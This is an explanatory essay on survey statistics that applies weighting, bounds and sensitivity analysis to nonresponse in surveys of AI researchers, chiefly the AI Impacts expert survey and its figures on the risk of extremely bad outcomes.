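# Weighting, bounds and sensitivity analysis for nonresponse in surveys of AI researchers

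## What the surveys report and who did not answer

Since at least 2009, research teams have asked people who work on artificial intelligence when they expect machines to match human abilities, and how good or bad they expect the consequences to be. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (the "AI Impacts survey"), which AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace, has run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In a widely quoted result from the 2023 wave, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcomes from advanced AI (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

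That 38%, called the headline share from here on, is a share of the 2,704 people who answered the question. The team sent its invitation to 18,459 working email addresses, so about 85% of the people it could reach did not answer. This nonresponse distorts a figure only if the people who did not answer would have answered differently from those who did. There are three main ways to deal with that possibility. Weighting counts respondents from under-represented groups more heavily. Bounding finds the lowest and highest values the figure could take, whatever the missing people believe. Sensitivity analysis estimates how different the missing people would have to be before a conclusion failed. All three depend on what the researchers asked, whom they asked and how many replied.

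### The questions behind the figures

The 38% comes from a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist" and asked how positive or negative they expected its overall long-run impact on humanity to be. Respondents divided 100 percentage points among five kinds of impact. The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between them were a mildly good, a roughly neutral and a mildly bad outcome. The 38% is the share of respondents who put 10 points or more on "extremely bad".

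The figure is conditional on HLMI arriving and has no time limit, and extinction is only an example of what a respondent might have had in mind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, Grace lists this last point among the survey's real limitations. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and she thinks literal extinction may account for a small part of the total probability they gave.

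Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause and the time limit.

| Question | Cause | Time limit | Answers in 2023 | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | HLMI, assumed to exist | none | 2,704 | 38% |
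| Extinction, general | "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 47% |
| Extinction, loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 51% |
| Extinction, this century | "future AI advances" | within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The spread in the last column has little to do with nonresponse. The survey software assigned the three extinction questions at random, so the groups that answered them differ only by chance. The question with a hundred-year limit drew lower numbers, which is reasonable. The loss-of-control question drew higher numbers than the general one, which is odder, because extinction through loss of control can't be likelier than extinction from AI advances in general. The four-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors (calculated from the published shares and counts), so chance could account for it. Naming a mechanism may also make a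 disaster easier to imagine.

The outcomes question drew the lowest share, although it assumes that HLMI exists, which should raise the probability if it has any effect. One possible reason is that respondents who must divide 100 points among five outcomes may leave less for the worst one than those who write down a single number. Among the same pool of respondents, the share ranges from 38% to 51% depending on the question. This 13-point difference is a useful comparison for any estimate of how far nonresponse might move the share.

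Grace and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about the threshold. In their abstract, their passage on the outcomes question and their summary, they write that respondents gave "at least" a 10% chance. In their passage on the three extinction questions, they write that 47%, 51% and 41% gave a "greater than 10%" chance. They use "at least" for the same range in the summary, so the two descriptions can't both be right.

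The difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" matters because people answer questions like these in round numbers. On the outcomes question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, 38% gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. Many of the 38% presumably wrote exactly 10%, and the stricter wording would exclude them.

The correct wording is "at least 10%", not "more than 10%", and the published median confirms this for the loss-of-control question. AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), reports a median of 10% for that question. The median would have been higher if 51% of respondents had given more than 10%, but it is consistent with 51% giving at least 10%. Grace and colleagues' preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also uses "at least" and gives the range to one decimal place, as 37.8% to 51.4%. Restating the finding as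 "38% see more than a 10% chance" therefore overstates it by an unknown and possibly large amount.

### Whom AI Impacts invited in 2023, and who replied

The population for the 2023 wave was everyone who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The 2022 wave had covered only a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and then searched the papers and other places for email addresses.

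The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risks, so that people's opinions about risk would not affect whether they took part. Recipients could still have found out more, because the emails included some team members' names and affiliations and linked to earlier waves of the survey.

The team first ran a pilot with two random groups of 1,003 addresses each, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, and the team then extended the offer to everyone. It estimated that the survey would take a median of 16 minutes. People outside the pilot received an advance notice, an invitation on 15 October and reminders on 17, 20, 22 and 23 October. The survey closed on 24 October.

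These are the counts at each stage. The percentages in the last column are calculations from them.

| Stage | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 | |
| Email address found | 20,066 | |
| Address working | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 17.7% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15.0% |
| Answered the outcomes question | 2,704 | 14.6% |
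| Finished the survey | 2,650 | 14.4% |

AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15%, which is the fifth row divided by the third, so a "response" means at least one answered question. The denominator is the frame, the list of people the team could have invited, which consists of authors at the six venues with a working address. It excludes roughly 3,300 authors because the team found no address for them or the email bounced. Including them would lower the rate to just under 13%. However, a "working" address is only one from which no failure notice came back. Some invitations must have landed in spam folders or in accounts people had abandoned when they changed jobs, so the response rate among people who read the invitation was probably higher than 15%.

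Nearly all of the nonresponse came from people who never opened the survey, 15,189 of the 18,459 with working addresses. Another 492, or 15% of those who opened it, left without answering anything. According to AI Impacts, these 492 could have seen at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third page mentions human extinction. Any researchers who left because of the survey's content are therefore among these 492 and the few who dropped out later. The 15,189 who never opened it could have judged it only from the emails, including the links and names in them.

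### The December 2024 wave

AI Impacts fielded its next wave in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The counts below come from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article from the Czech outlet SMARTmania, also reports that about a tenth of those contacted responded.

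This 10% is a share of all the addresses that AI Impacts wrote to, whereas the 15% reported for 2023 leaves out bounced addresses. With those included, the 2023 rate was 13.8% (2,778 out of 20,066). Response therefore fell from about 14% to about 10%, a smaller drop than the two published rates suggest.

The mistaken invitations are a bigger problem. The team discarded 472 replies, 23% of the total, because they came from people invited by mistake, and some of the 17,822 people who did not reply must have been invited by mistake too. If the 472 were the only mistakes, 1,580 of 19,402 eligible authors replied, which is 8%. If wrongly invited people replied at the same rate as everybody else, the rate among eligible authors is 10%. If they were less likely to reply because the invitation made no sense to them, the rate is higher than 10%. Choosing between these rates requires knowing how many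 of the people who didn't reply were eligible. The calculations below use 10%, but the true rate could be a few percentage points higher or lower.

Portfolio also reports the survey team's caution that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies have published less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. This gap in the sampling frame would remain even if every invited author had replied.

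The press reported that 51% of respondents in this wave gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcomes, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. The 51% pools the 1,489 answers to the three extinction questions, so it isn't an update of the earlier 38%, which came from the outcomes question. Pooling the three extinction questions of 2023 in the same way, weighted by number of answers, gives about 47% (calculated from the published shares).

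### Three reasons for a missing answer

The results list 2,778 respondents in total and 655 answers to a question about extinction. These figures don't show that most respondents refused to answer the question. Critics of the survey have made versions of that claim, which confuses three different things.

Unit nonresponse means that an invited person answered no questions. In 2023 there were 15,681 unit nonrespondents, including the 492 who opened the survey and left.

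Item nonresponse, where someone takes part but skips a question or leaves before reaching it, was low. Grace and colleagues found that people answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Even the most-skipped question, about when the job of AI researcher will become automatable, was answered by 90% of those who saw it. The outcomes question was the only one that respondents could not skip. Anyone who objected to it had to answer or close the window, so refusals would show up as departures. Of the 2,778 people who answered at least one question, 2,704 answered this one, leaving 74 who did not. If all 74 would have given less than 10%, the headline share would fall from 37.8% to 36.8%. If all 74 would have given 10% or more, it would rise to 39.5%. Item nonresponse can therefore move the figure by at most 1.7 points.

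The 655 answers are the result of random assignment. To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to a random fraction of respondents, between 5% and 50% of them according to AI Impacts. About half of the respondents got the general extinction question and about a quarter got each of the others. Together the three questions drew 2,637 answers, equal to 95% of the number of respondents. Because the assignment was random, the people who got a question are an unbiased sample of all respondents. (Statisticians call answers missing for this kind of reason "missing completely at random".) The smaller sample only makes the estimates less precise. The usual 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way for the 41% from 655 answers, against about 2 points for the 38% from 2,704 answers. These margins cover only chance variation among people who respond. They don't account for differences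 between those people and everyone else on the list, so a figure with a small margin of error can still be badly off.

Of the three, then, only unit nonresponse could do serious damage to the headline share.

### From missing answers to bias

How much damage it does follows from one line of arithmetic. Let *r* be the response rate. The people on the list are either respondents, a fraction *r*, or nonrespondents, a fraction 1 − *r*, and so the share of the whole population above the threshold is a weighted average of the shares in the two groups:

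population share = *r* × respondents' share + (1 − *r*) × nonrespondents' share

The bias is the amount by which the survey's figure exceeds the population share. Subtracting the right-hand side from the respondents' share and collecting terms gives:

bias = (1 − *r*) × (respondents' share − nonrespondents' share)

This is an identity. It holds for any survey and any question, with no assumption about why people failed to answer.

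Suppose, for illustration, that the nonrespondents' share in 2023 was 28%, ten points below the respondents' 38%. With a response rate *r* of 15%, the population share is 0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 28 = 29.5%, and the bias is 8.5 points. If the nonrespondents' share were also 38%, the bias would be zero, however few people replied.

When *r* is as low as it is in these surveys, the first factor is close to 1 and changes little. A fall in the response rate from 15% to 10% raises it from 0.85 to 0.90, so a ten-point gap between respondents and nonrespondents gives a bias of 9 points instead of 8.5. To halve the bias by recruitment alone, with the gap unchanged, AI Impacts would have needed *r* to reach about 58%, nearly four times what it got. The size of the bias therefore depends almost entirely on the gap, which cannot be calculated without the nonrespondents' answers, and nobody has observed those.

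Grace and colleagues point out that 15% is within the typical range for a large expert survey. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and invitation lists of more than 20,000 people tended to yield about 10%. This is a fair reply to the criticism that the team recruited carelessly, but it has almost no bearing on the bias. The gap between respondents and nonrespondents can be large in a survey with an ordinary response rate and absent in one with a poor rate. The vague invitation is more relevant, since it was an attempt to keep that gap small. The $50 payment may have helped with both the response rate and the gap, if it brought in people who didn't much care about the topic.

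The nonrespondents' share has to describe the answers they would have given if they had taken the survey, because many of them may have no settled view. The same is true of plenty of respondents. Only about one in ten said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and some of the rest presumably came up with a number on the spot.

Whether a gap can be repaired depends on where it comes from. Researchers know some traits of the people on the list, such as gender, region and seniority. Write *X* for those traits, *Y* for whether a person would give at least a 10% chance, and *R* for whether the person responds. The answers are *missing at random* if, among people with the same known traits, responding has nothing to do with the answer:

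Pr(*R* = 1 | *Y*, *X*) = Pr(*R* = 1 | *X*)

The name is a little misleading, because some groups may well respond far more often than others. The condition is only that, within each group, whether people respond doesn't depend on their opinions. In 2023, for example, women took part less often than men and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. If the women who replied think like the women who didn't, and the same is true of the men, then the gap between respondents and nonrespondents comes entirely from their different proportions of men and women. An analyst can remove it by weighting women's answers to match their share of everyone contacted.

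The answers are *missing not at random* if responding still depends on the opinion after the analyst has accounted for the known traits. For example, a researcher might recognise the survey from an earlier year and decline because she thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing. AI Impacts knows of a few people who have declined for reasons of this sort. She might have given extremely bad outcomes a probability of 1%, while another woman of the same region and seniority who does reply gives them 15%. Giving the second woman more weight to make up for the first then makes the estimate less accurate.

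Whether answers are missing at random depends on what the analyst knows. If the invitation list recorded each author's attitude to the debate over present and future harms, the refusal in this example could count as missing at random given that attitude, and weighting could correct for it, but the list doesn't record this. The analyst also can't tell from the 2,704 answers whether the rest are missing at random, because the people who replied could have given exactly the same answers in either case.

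## How weights are built from what is known about authors

To build weights, an analyst needs to know about the people who didn't answer as well as those who did. Telephone pollsters know little about people who don't pick up, so they usually compare respondents with census totals instead. The frame for a survey of authors is a list of named people with publications. An analyst can therefore look up each person's citation count, workplace, region, publication venue and PhD start date, whether or not they replied.

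Weights that made respondents match the traits of all the authors AI Impacts listed in 2023 would also partly correct for the absence of the roughly 3,300 for whom it had no working address. They couldn't account for researchers who don't publish at the six venues, since those researchers aren't on the list.

### Comparing respondents with nonrespondents

Looking up eighteen thousand people by hand takes a lot of work, so survey teams have looked up samples. For the 2016 wave of the AI Impacts survey, the team collected demographic data on 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 nonrespondents (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The respondents came from 43 countries, compared with 52 for everyone sampled.

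*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had published at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences. A regression of response on demographic traits showed that respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it) and were more likely to work in academia than nonrespondents. Men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of nonrespondents.

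An appendix to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents from the 2023 wave by gender, region, the year they began their PhD, citations, and work in industry or academia. Respondents were again less likely to work in industry or to be highly cited.

The appendix reports the four largest differences on two different scales. For industry and for women, it compares how common the group was among respondents with how common it was among nonrespondents. For highly cited authors and for people in Asia, it compares the group's chance of responding with the overall response rate. The first measure can be converted to the second. If a group is *a* times as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and the overall response rate is *r*, its chance of responding is *a* / (*ra* + 1 − *r*) times the average. The last three columns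 below are calculated with *r* at 15%.

| Group | Published comparison | Chance of responding, relative to average | Implied response rate | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 65% | 9.8% | 1.54 |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | 70% | 10.5% | 1.44 |
| 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | 69% | 10.4% | 1.45 |
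| In Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | 84% | 12.6% | 1.19 |

The weight in the last column is one divided by the group's relative chance of responding. If this were the only trait that mattered, an analyst would count each respondent from that group that many times.

The team wrote in their abstract that "most groups responded at similar rates". This is fair for region but overstates the similarity for industry. The appendix text gives only a ratio, which doesn't determine the exact rates. If we assume that 28% of respondents work in industry, then about 10% of industry authors responded, compared with about 19% of everyone else.

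### What guessed traits and a small sample do to the weights

The team worked from its "best guesses from available public data", and some of these guesses must be wrong. A PhD student may be on a long internship, a professor may spend half the week at a company, and the affiliation printed on a 2022 paper may be out of date by October 2023. If the errors are equally common among respondents and nonrespondents, they make the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 28% of respondents worked in industry, and this was 61% of the share among nonrespondents. If the team had mislabelled one in ten industry researchers as working elsewhere, and one in ten of the others as working in industry, it would have found a ratio of 69% and a weight of 1.38 instead of 1.54. The published differences therefore probably understate the real ones a little.

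Weights can also go wrong when respondents' traits come from the questionnaire and nonrespondents' traits come from a web search. People may describe themselves differently from how a stranger would classify them, and the weights would then correct for that mismatch as if it were a difference in who answered. Both groups need the same lookup, even where respondents have supplied better information about themselves.

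Sample size is the larger problem. According to the appendix, women make up around one in ten of either group. If they were 8% of respondents, the comparison rests on about 30 women who answered and 71 who did not. The 95% interval around the 66%, calculated from those counts, runs from about 44% to 99%, and the weight for a woman could be anywhere from 1.0 (no adjustment) to 2.1. Industry is a larger group, so its ratio is more precise, with an interval of about 51% to 73% and a weight between 1.3 and 1.8. These ranges cover only sampling error, and the guessing errors add further uncertainty.

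The team could shrink them by looking up more people, and eventually everyone. It would have to look up all 2,778 respondents anyway, because weighting requires knowing each respondent's group, and the comparison covered only 369 of them.

### Post-stratification

The most direct way to use such traits is to sort everybody on the list into cells. A cell is a combination of traits, such as "women in industry with fewer than 1,000 citations". Write *N* for the number of people in the frame and *N*ₕ for the number in cell *h*, and *n* and *n*ₕ for the same counts among respondents. Post-stratification gives each respondent in cell *h* the weight

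*w*ₕ = (*N*ₕ / *N*) ÷ (*n*ₕ / *n*)

which is the cell's share of the frame divided by its share of the respondents. The weighted estimate is then

estimate = sum over all cells of (*N*ₕ / *N*) × (share of the cell's respondents above the threshold)

When gender is the only trait used and women make up 8% of respondents and 11.5% of the frame, each woman gets a weight of 1.44 and each man 0.96. The weighted estimate is correct, apart from chance, if answers are missing at random within each cell (here, each gender).

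The method breaks down when cells are small. If a cell has people in the frame but no respondents, its share above the threshold is undefined and the formula has no value. Two genders, four regions, industry or academia, and two citation levels make 32 cells. The 2,704 answers to the 2023 outcomes question would average 84 per cell, but they would be spread unevenly. The smallest regional group that the team reports, people whose undergraduate studies were outside Asia, Europe and North America, made up 72 of the 1,609 respondents it could place. Suppose 8% of respondents are women, 28% work in industry, 24% have 1,000 or more citations, and these traits are unrelated to each other. The expected number of highly cited women in industry from that region among the 2,704 is then 0.65. The cell may well be empty, and if it contains one person, her answer has to represent everyone like her in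 the frame.

Post-stratification also needs the frame count *N*ₕ for every combination of traits, and a sample of 589 nonrespondents is too small to provide these counts. An average cell would contain around 18 nonrespondents, and rare cells far fewer.

Analysts usually respond by merging cells. They might drop region for women, for example, or combine the two levels of citations within industry. Each merger brings back some of the assumption that the method was meant to avoid, that people in the merged cells would have answered alike. The alternative is to match each trait separately rather than in combination.

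### Raking

Raking adjusts respondents' weights to match the total for each trait in the frame, such as the share in industry and the share with 1,000 or more citations. It doesn't require knowing how many people have both traits. The analyst multiplies the weights so that the first trait matches its total, then does the same for the second, which slightly disturbs the first, and repeats both steps until the weights barely change. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published the algorithm in 1940 for adjusting census tables.

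This example uses an invented survey with 1,000 respondents, sorted by workplace and citations. A person counts as "concerned" if they give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Among respondents, 28% work in industry and 24% have at least 1,000 citations, compared with 40% and 32% in the invented sampling frame. These gaps are slightly smaller than the real ones in 2023.

| Cell | Respondents | Concerned | After matching workplace | After matching citations | Weight after one cycle |
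|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia, under 1,000 citations | 560 | 40% | 466.7 | 421.8 | 0.75 |
| Academia, 1,000 or more | 160 | 36% | 133.3 | 172.3 | 1.08 |
| Industry, under 1,000 | 200 | 37% | 285.7 | 258.2 | 1.29 |
| Industry, 1,000 or more | 80 | 34% | 114.3 | 147.7 | 1.85 |
| All | 1,000 | 38.3% | 1,000 | 1,000 | |

The first step matches the workplace totals. Industry should make up 400 of the 1,000 but has 280, so the analyst multiplies both industry cells by 400/280, or 1.43. Academia should have 600 but has 720, so the analyst multiplies both academic cells by 600/720, or 0.83.

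The second step adjusts the cells to match the citation totals. After the first step, the two highly cited cells add up to 247.6 but should add up to 320, so the second step multiplies both by 1.29. The other two add up to 752.4 but should add up to 680, so it multiplies both by 0.90. This finishes one cycle. Dividing each cell's new total by its number of respondents gives the weight in the last column. A highly cited respondent in industry now counts almost two and a half times as much as an academic with few citations.

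Multiplying the new totals by the concerned shares gives 376.5 concerned people in 1,000. The estimate has moved from 38.3% to about 37.6%.

The second step moved workplace slightly off its target, so industry is now at 40.6% instead of 40%. A second cycle brings it to within a hundredth of a percentage point of the target, and the estimate moves from 37.65% after the first cycle to 37.67%, where it settles. Raking takes very few cycles with two traits and moderate gaps. It can take much longer, or never settle, with many traits or with totals that contradict each other because they come from different sources.

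Heavy reweighting changes the estimate little because the share of respondents who are concerned is similar in all four cells, ranging from 34% to 40%. Any weighted average of the cells must fall in that range. Weighting on a trait changes the estimate only if the trait is related to both responding and opinion, and in this table the relation to opinion is weak.

Raking assumes that the association between the two traits is the same in the frame as among the respondents, because multiplying whole rows and columns leaves that association unchanged. If highly cited people in industry are harder to reach than their workplace and their citations would each predict, raking gives them too little weight. For example, if the frame actually had 160 such people per 1,000, raking would still put the number at about 146. With the other cells at 440, 160 and 240 (in the order of the table) to match the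 same totals, post-stratification would give 37.68%, practically the same as raking. The error would matter if people in that one cell held very different opinions from the rest.

An empty cell does no harm in raking, provided that every category of each trait has some respondents. This is the main reason to prefer raking for a survey where the best information about nonrespondents comes from 589 people, a sample large enough to estimate four or five totals reasonably well.

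### What the weights cost in precision

Weighted answers are noisier than unweighted ones, because the estimate now depends more heavily on a smaller number of people. Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, proposed a simple measure of the loss, which is now known as Kish's design effect:

design effect = *n* × (sum of the squared weights) ÷ (sum of the weights)²

The design effect from weighting equals 1 when all weights are equal and rises as they spread out. For the invented table it is 1.11 after one cycle. Dividing 1,000 by 1.11 gives an effective sample of about 900, so weighting reduces precision about as much as losing 100 respondents would. The 95% margin of error on the concerned share widens only slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 points. The formula is approximate because it leaves out any relation between the weights and the answers.

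A similar calculation for the real 2023 survey gives a design effect of about 1.2. It uses the weights in the first table, takes respondents to be 28% in industry, 24% at 1,000 or more citations, 8% women and 39% in Asia, and assumes that these four traits are unrelated among them. Weighting would widen the margin of error on the headline share from 1.8 to 2.0 points, which is too small a loss of precision to justify leaving the survey unweighted. The loss would matter more for the extinction question with a hundred-year limit, which only 655 people answered.

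### Inverse-propensity weighting

Both methods so far put people into categories, which loses information when a continuous measure such as citations or years since the PhD is cut at one threshold. Inverse-propensity weighting instead estimates each person's chance of responding, called the propensity, and weights each respondent by one divided by that chance. If industry authors with a given record have a 10% chance of responding, on average one in ten replies, so each respondent counts for ten people. An academic with a 20% chance counts for five.

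The analyst puts everyone in the frame into one table, with their traits and whether they responded. A logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no event from several traits at once, estimates each person's propensity to respond. The analyst then weights each respondent by the inverse of that propensity and takes the weighted average of their answers. If the regression has a separate term for every cell and nothing else, the estimated propensity in a cell is its response rate, *n*ₕ / *N*ₕ, and the result is identical to post-stratification. A regression with fewer terms smooths the estimates for small cells by also using data from other cells.

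Extreme weights are the main weakness of this method. A respondent with an estimated response propensity of 1% gets a weight of 100, in a survey where the average weight is below 7, and one unusual answer from that person can shift the estimate by itself. The low propensity may also be an error in the regression. Analysts therefore trim the weights by setting a ceiling and lowering any weight above it. Trimming makes the estimate more stable but undoes part of the correction for the people least likely to respond, so where to set the ceiling is a judgment call.

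AI Impacts could use this method without looking up the whole frame. The 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents are random samples of their groups, so a logistic regression on these 958 people estimates the effects of the traits correctly. It overestimates the overall response rate because respondents are heavily overrepresented, but this is easy to correct using the known response rate. The number of nonrespondents is again the limit, since 589 would be enough for a handful of traits but not for many combinations of them.

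### An example with traits known for everyone contacted

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the full procedure. The survey asked researchers with recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate research ideas that language models had generated from their own papers. The team invited 112,101 people, of whom 6,749 (6%) took part and 5,259 (4.7%) gave usable ratings. The people invited were not AI researchers, and the team deliberately left out arXiv, the preprint server on which most AI research appears. The survey is useful here because the team had data on everyone it contacted.

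For each of those people it knew the field, the average number of publications and citations per year, the academic age (years since the first publication) and the share of the person's papers that involved AI. It fitted a logistic regression separately in each field, so that seniority could affect response differently in medicine and in chemistry. It included squares and pairwise products of the traits, so that the effect of one could bend or depend on another. It then limited the estimated propensities to the range from 0.02 to 0.98 and gave each respondent the weight

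*w* = (overall chance of responding) ÷ (estimated propensity)

The numerator rescales the weights so that a typical respondent has a weight near 1, without changing any weighted average. Finally, the team winsorised the weights by lowering the largest 1% to the 99th-percentile value, then rescaled all the weights to average exactly 1.

The lower limit of 0.02 on propensities caps the weights before the final rescaling. With an overall response rate of 5% or 6%, the largest possible weight is between 2.3 and 3 (calculated from the two response rates). Scientists whose real chance of answering was 0.5% therefore get the same weight as those at 2%. The upper limit of 0.98 almost certainly affected no one.

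After this reweighting, the study's main regression coefficients kept their sign, approximate size and significance. This is reassuring about its conclusions, such as that scientists prefer ideas that resemble their own, but it is weaker evidence about weighting in general. First, a change in who answers can shift the average rating without changing the relation between two ratings, and the widely quoted figures from surveys of AI researchers are averages and shares. Second, Bao and colleagues report that respondents and nonrespondents did not differ systematically on any trait they observed. If so, most weights were near 1, and reweighting could not have changed the coefficients much.

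The claim of similarity rests on a correlation of 0.98 between the mix of 117 subtopics among respondents and the mix in all the papers. Sizeable gaps can remain even with a correlation that high. Cardiovascular papers made up 11.4% of the medical papers but only 7.8% of the respondents' medical papers, a ratio of 69%. This shortfall is as large as the one for highly cited authors in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Ratios for individual groups are more informative than a single correlation because they show which groups are underrepresented.

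The share of a person's papers that involve AI is the most interesting trait on the list because it is closer to an opinion than age or citations are. In a survey of AI authors, an analyst could similarly classify the titles and abstracts of papers by everyone in the frame and record who has written about safety, fairness or the social effects of AI. If such authors are more likely to respond to a survey about the future of AI and also give different answers, weighting on this trait would remove a bias that weighting on gender and region leaves in place. It would still miss people with strong views who have never published on them.

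### Which surveys of AI researchers use weights

The methods appendix of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes how the team cleaned the answers, handled impossible probabilities and combined forecasts. It doesn't describe any weighting, so the 38% is unweighted. The team used the comparison of 369 and 589 people to argue that participation bias was unlikely to be strong, but didn't build weights from it.

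Zhang's group did much the same with the 2019 survey and came closer to a weighted result. It regressed response on demographic traits, which is the first half of inverse-propensity weighting. To finish, it would only have had to weight each respondent by the inverse of their predicted probability of responding. It concluded that there was no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias", although the same regression had found that response depended on h-index and workplace. Such differences bias results only for questions whose answers vary with h-index or workplace.

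The 2019 survey also illustrates two practical difficulties. The first is deciding which people the weights should describe. Of the 524 who responded, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions, and a few further exclusions left 296 in the forecasts. That is 11% of the 2,652 people contacted, compared with the published response rate of 20%. Weights that make the 524 resemble the frame may not do so for the 296, so the forecasts need their own weights. This matters little for the 2023 headline share, where item nonresponse was low. The second difficulty is defining the frame. A separate paper on the same survey, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reports the same 524 responses out of 3,030 people. The larger number probably includes the 352 participants in the 2016 survey whom the group contacted again, but adding them to the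 2,652 gives only 3,004. A weight is a group's share of the frame divided by its share of the respondents, so it changes when the frame does.

The 2021 paper compared AI researchers with 2,000 American adults. It used weights from the polling firm YouGov to make the adults' answers represent the US population, but it describes no weights for the researchers. It also mentions replacing missing answers with the "weighted overall mean", a phrase that may have come from the standard procedure it cites for handling missing data.

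*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a more recent survey, follows a similar pattern. It asked AI researchers and the American public whether AI systems could have experiences. The public sample was recruited on Prolific to match the population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, which balances the sample in advance, as weighting does afterwards. The methods section describes no comparable step for the researchers, of whom 582 out of 9,407 (6.2%) answered. This is the lowest response rate of the three surveys of AI researchers, so with weights, each respondent would have to represent more people on average than in the other two.

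Dreksler and colleagues drew their invitees at random from the list that AI Impacts had compiled for its 2023 wave, so the two surveys share a frame. Looking up the traits of everyone on the list once would serve both. Each survey would still need its own regression to estimate response propensities, because one got responses from 15% of the people it reached and the other from 6%, even though both paid about $50 and kept the invitation vague.

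Outsiders can't easily build these weights, because doing so means linking each set of answers to a named person's public record, and survey teams promise respondents confidentiality. AI Impacts has released anonymised data from 2023, but outside analysts can weight only on the traits that remain in the file. Zhang and colleagues declined to release their individual answers in full because the population is so small that readers might recognise someone.

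## How far weighting moves the answers

Weighting the 2023 survey properly would require getting the individual answers and looking up several thousand people. Published group totals are enough for a rough estimate of how much weighting would change the results, one trait at a time.

### The rule for one trait

Take one group, such as authors with 1,000 or more citations. Let *p* be its share of the respondents and *P* its share of the frame. Let *g* be the share of the group who gave a certain answer, and *o* the share of everyone else who gave it. Without weights, the survey's figure is *p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × *o*. Weighting on this trait replaces *p* with *P*, and subtracting the old figure from the new one gives:

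shift = (*P* − *p*) × (*g* − *o*)

The amount that weighting on a trait shifts the total is the product of how under-represented a group is and how differently it answers from the rest. If either is zero, the total doesn't change. Even when both are moderate, the shift is small. For example, weighting up a group that is 10 points short and answers 10 points differently shifts the total by only one point.

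AI Impacts publishes each group's figure next to the figure for all respondents, which includes the group itself. The difference from everyone else is therefore a little larger than the published one:

*g* − *o* = (*g* − overall figure) ÷ (1 − *p*)

The correction is small for a group that makes up 5% of respondents, but it doubles the difference for a group that makes up half.

### Seniority

The most detailed published breakdown is by seniority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* breaks down the share of respondents who put at least a 5% chance on extremely bad outcomes by citations, PhD start year and time in the field. That share is 57.8% for all respondents. The team didn't publish the same breakdown for the headline share, which uses a 10% threshold, so the shifts below apply to the 57.8%.

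| Group | Gave at least 5% | Share of respondents | Share of frame | Shift in the 57.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% | 24% | 35% | +0.2 points |
| Began PhD by 2003 | 54.7% | 10% | 20% | −0.3 points |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% | 50% | 65% | −1.0 points |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% | 5% | 20% | −1.5 points |

The paper doesn't give the size of any of these groups, so the third and fourth columns are assumptions. Only the first row uses a measured difference in response, the 69% relative rate for highly cited authors. The other three rows are deliberately exaggerated. In the last row, researchers with 20 years in their field would have to respond at about 4%, while the lowest rate implied for any group the team compared is about 10%. Even if the survey underrepresents these researchers by 15 points, the 57.8% falls only to about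 56.3%.

The team concluded that seniority had little effect on these opinions. This fits the citation figures, which follow no clear pattern. Of those with at least 100 citations, 62.3% gave 5% or more, compared with 56.3% of those with at least 10,000. The conclusion fits less well for time in the field, where the share falls steadily from 54.4% at five years to 51.4% at ten and 48.0% at twenty. Long-serving researchers do seem to be less worried, but they have little effect on the total because there are few of them.

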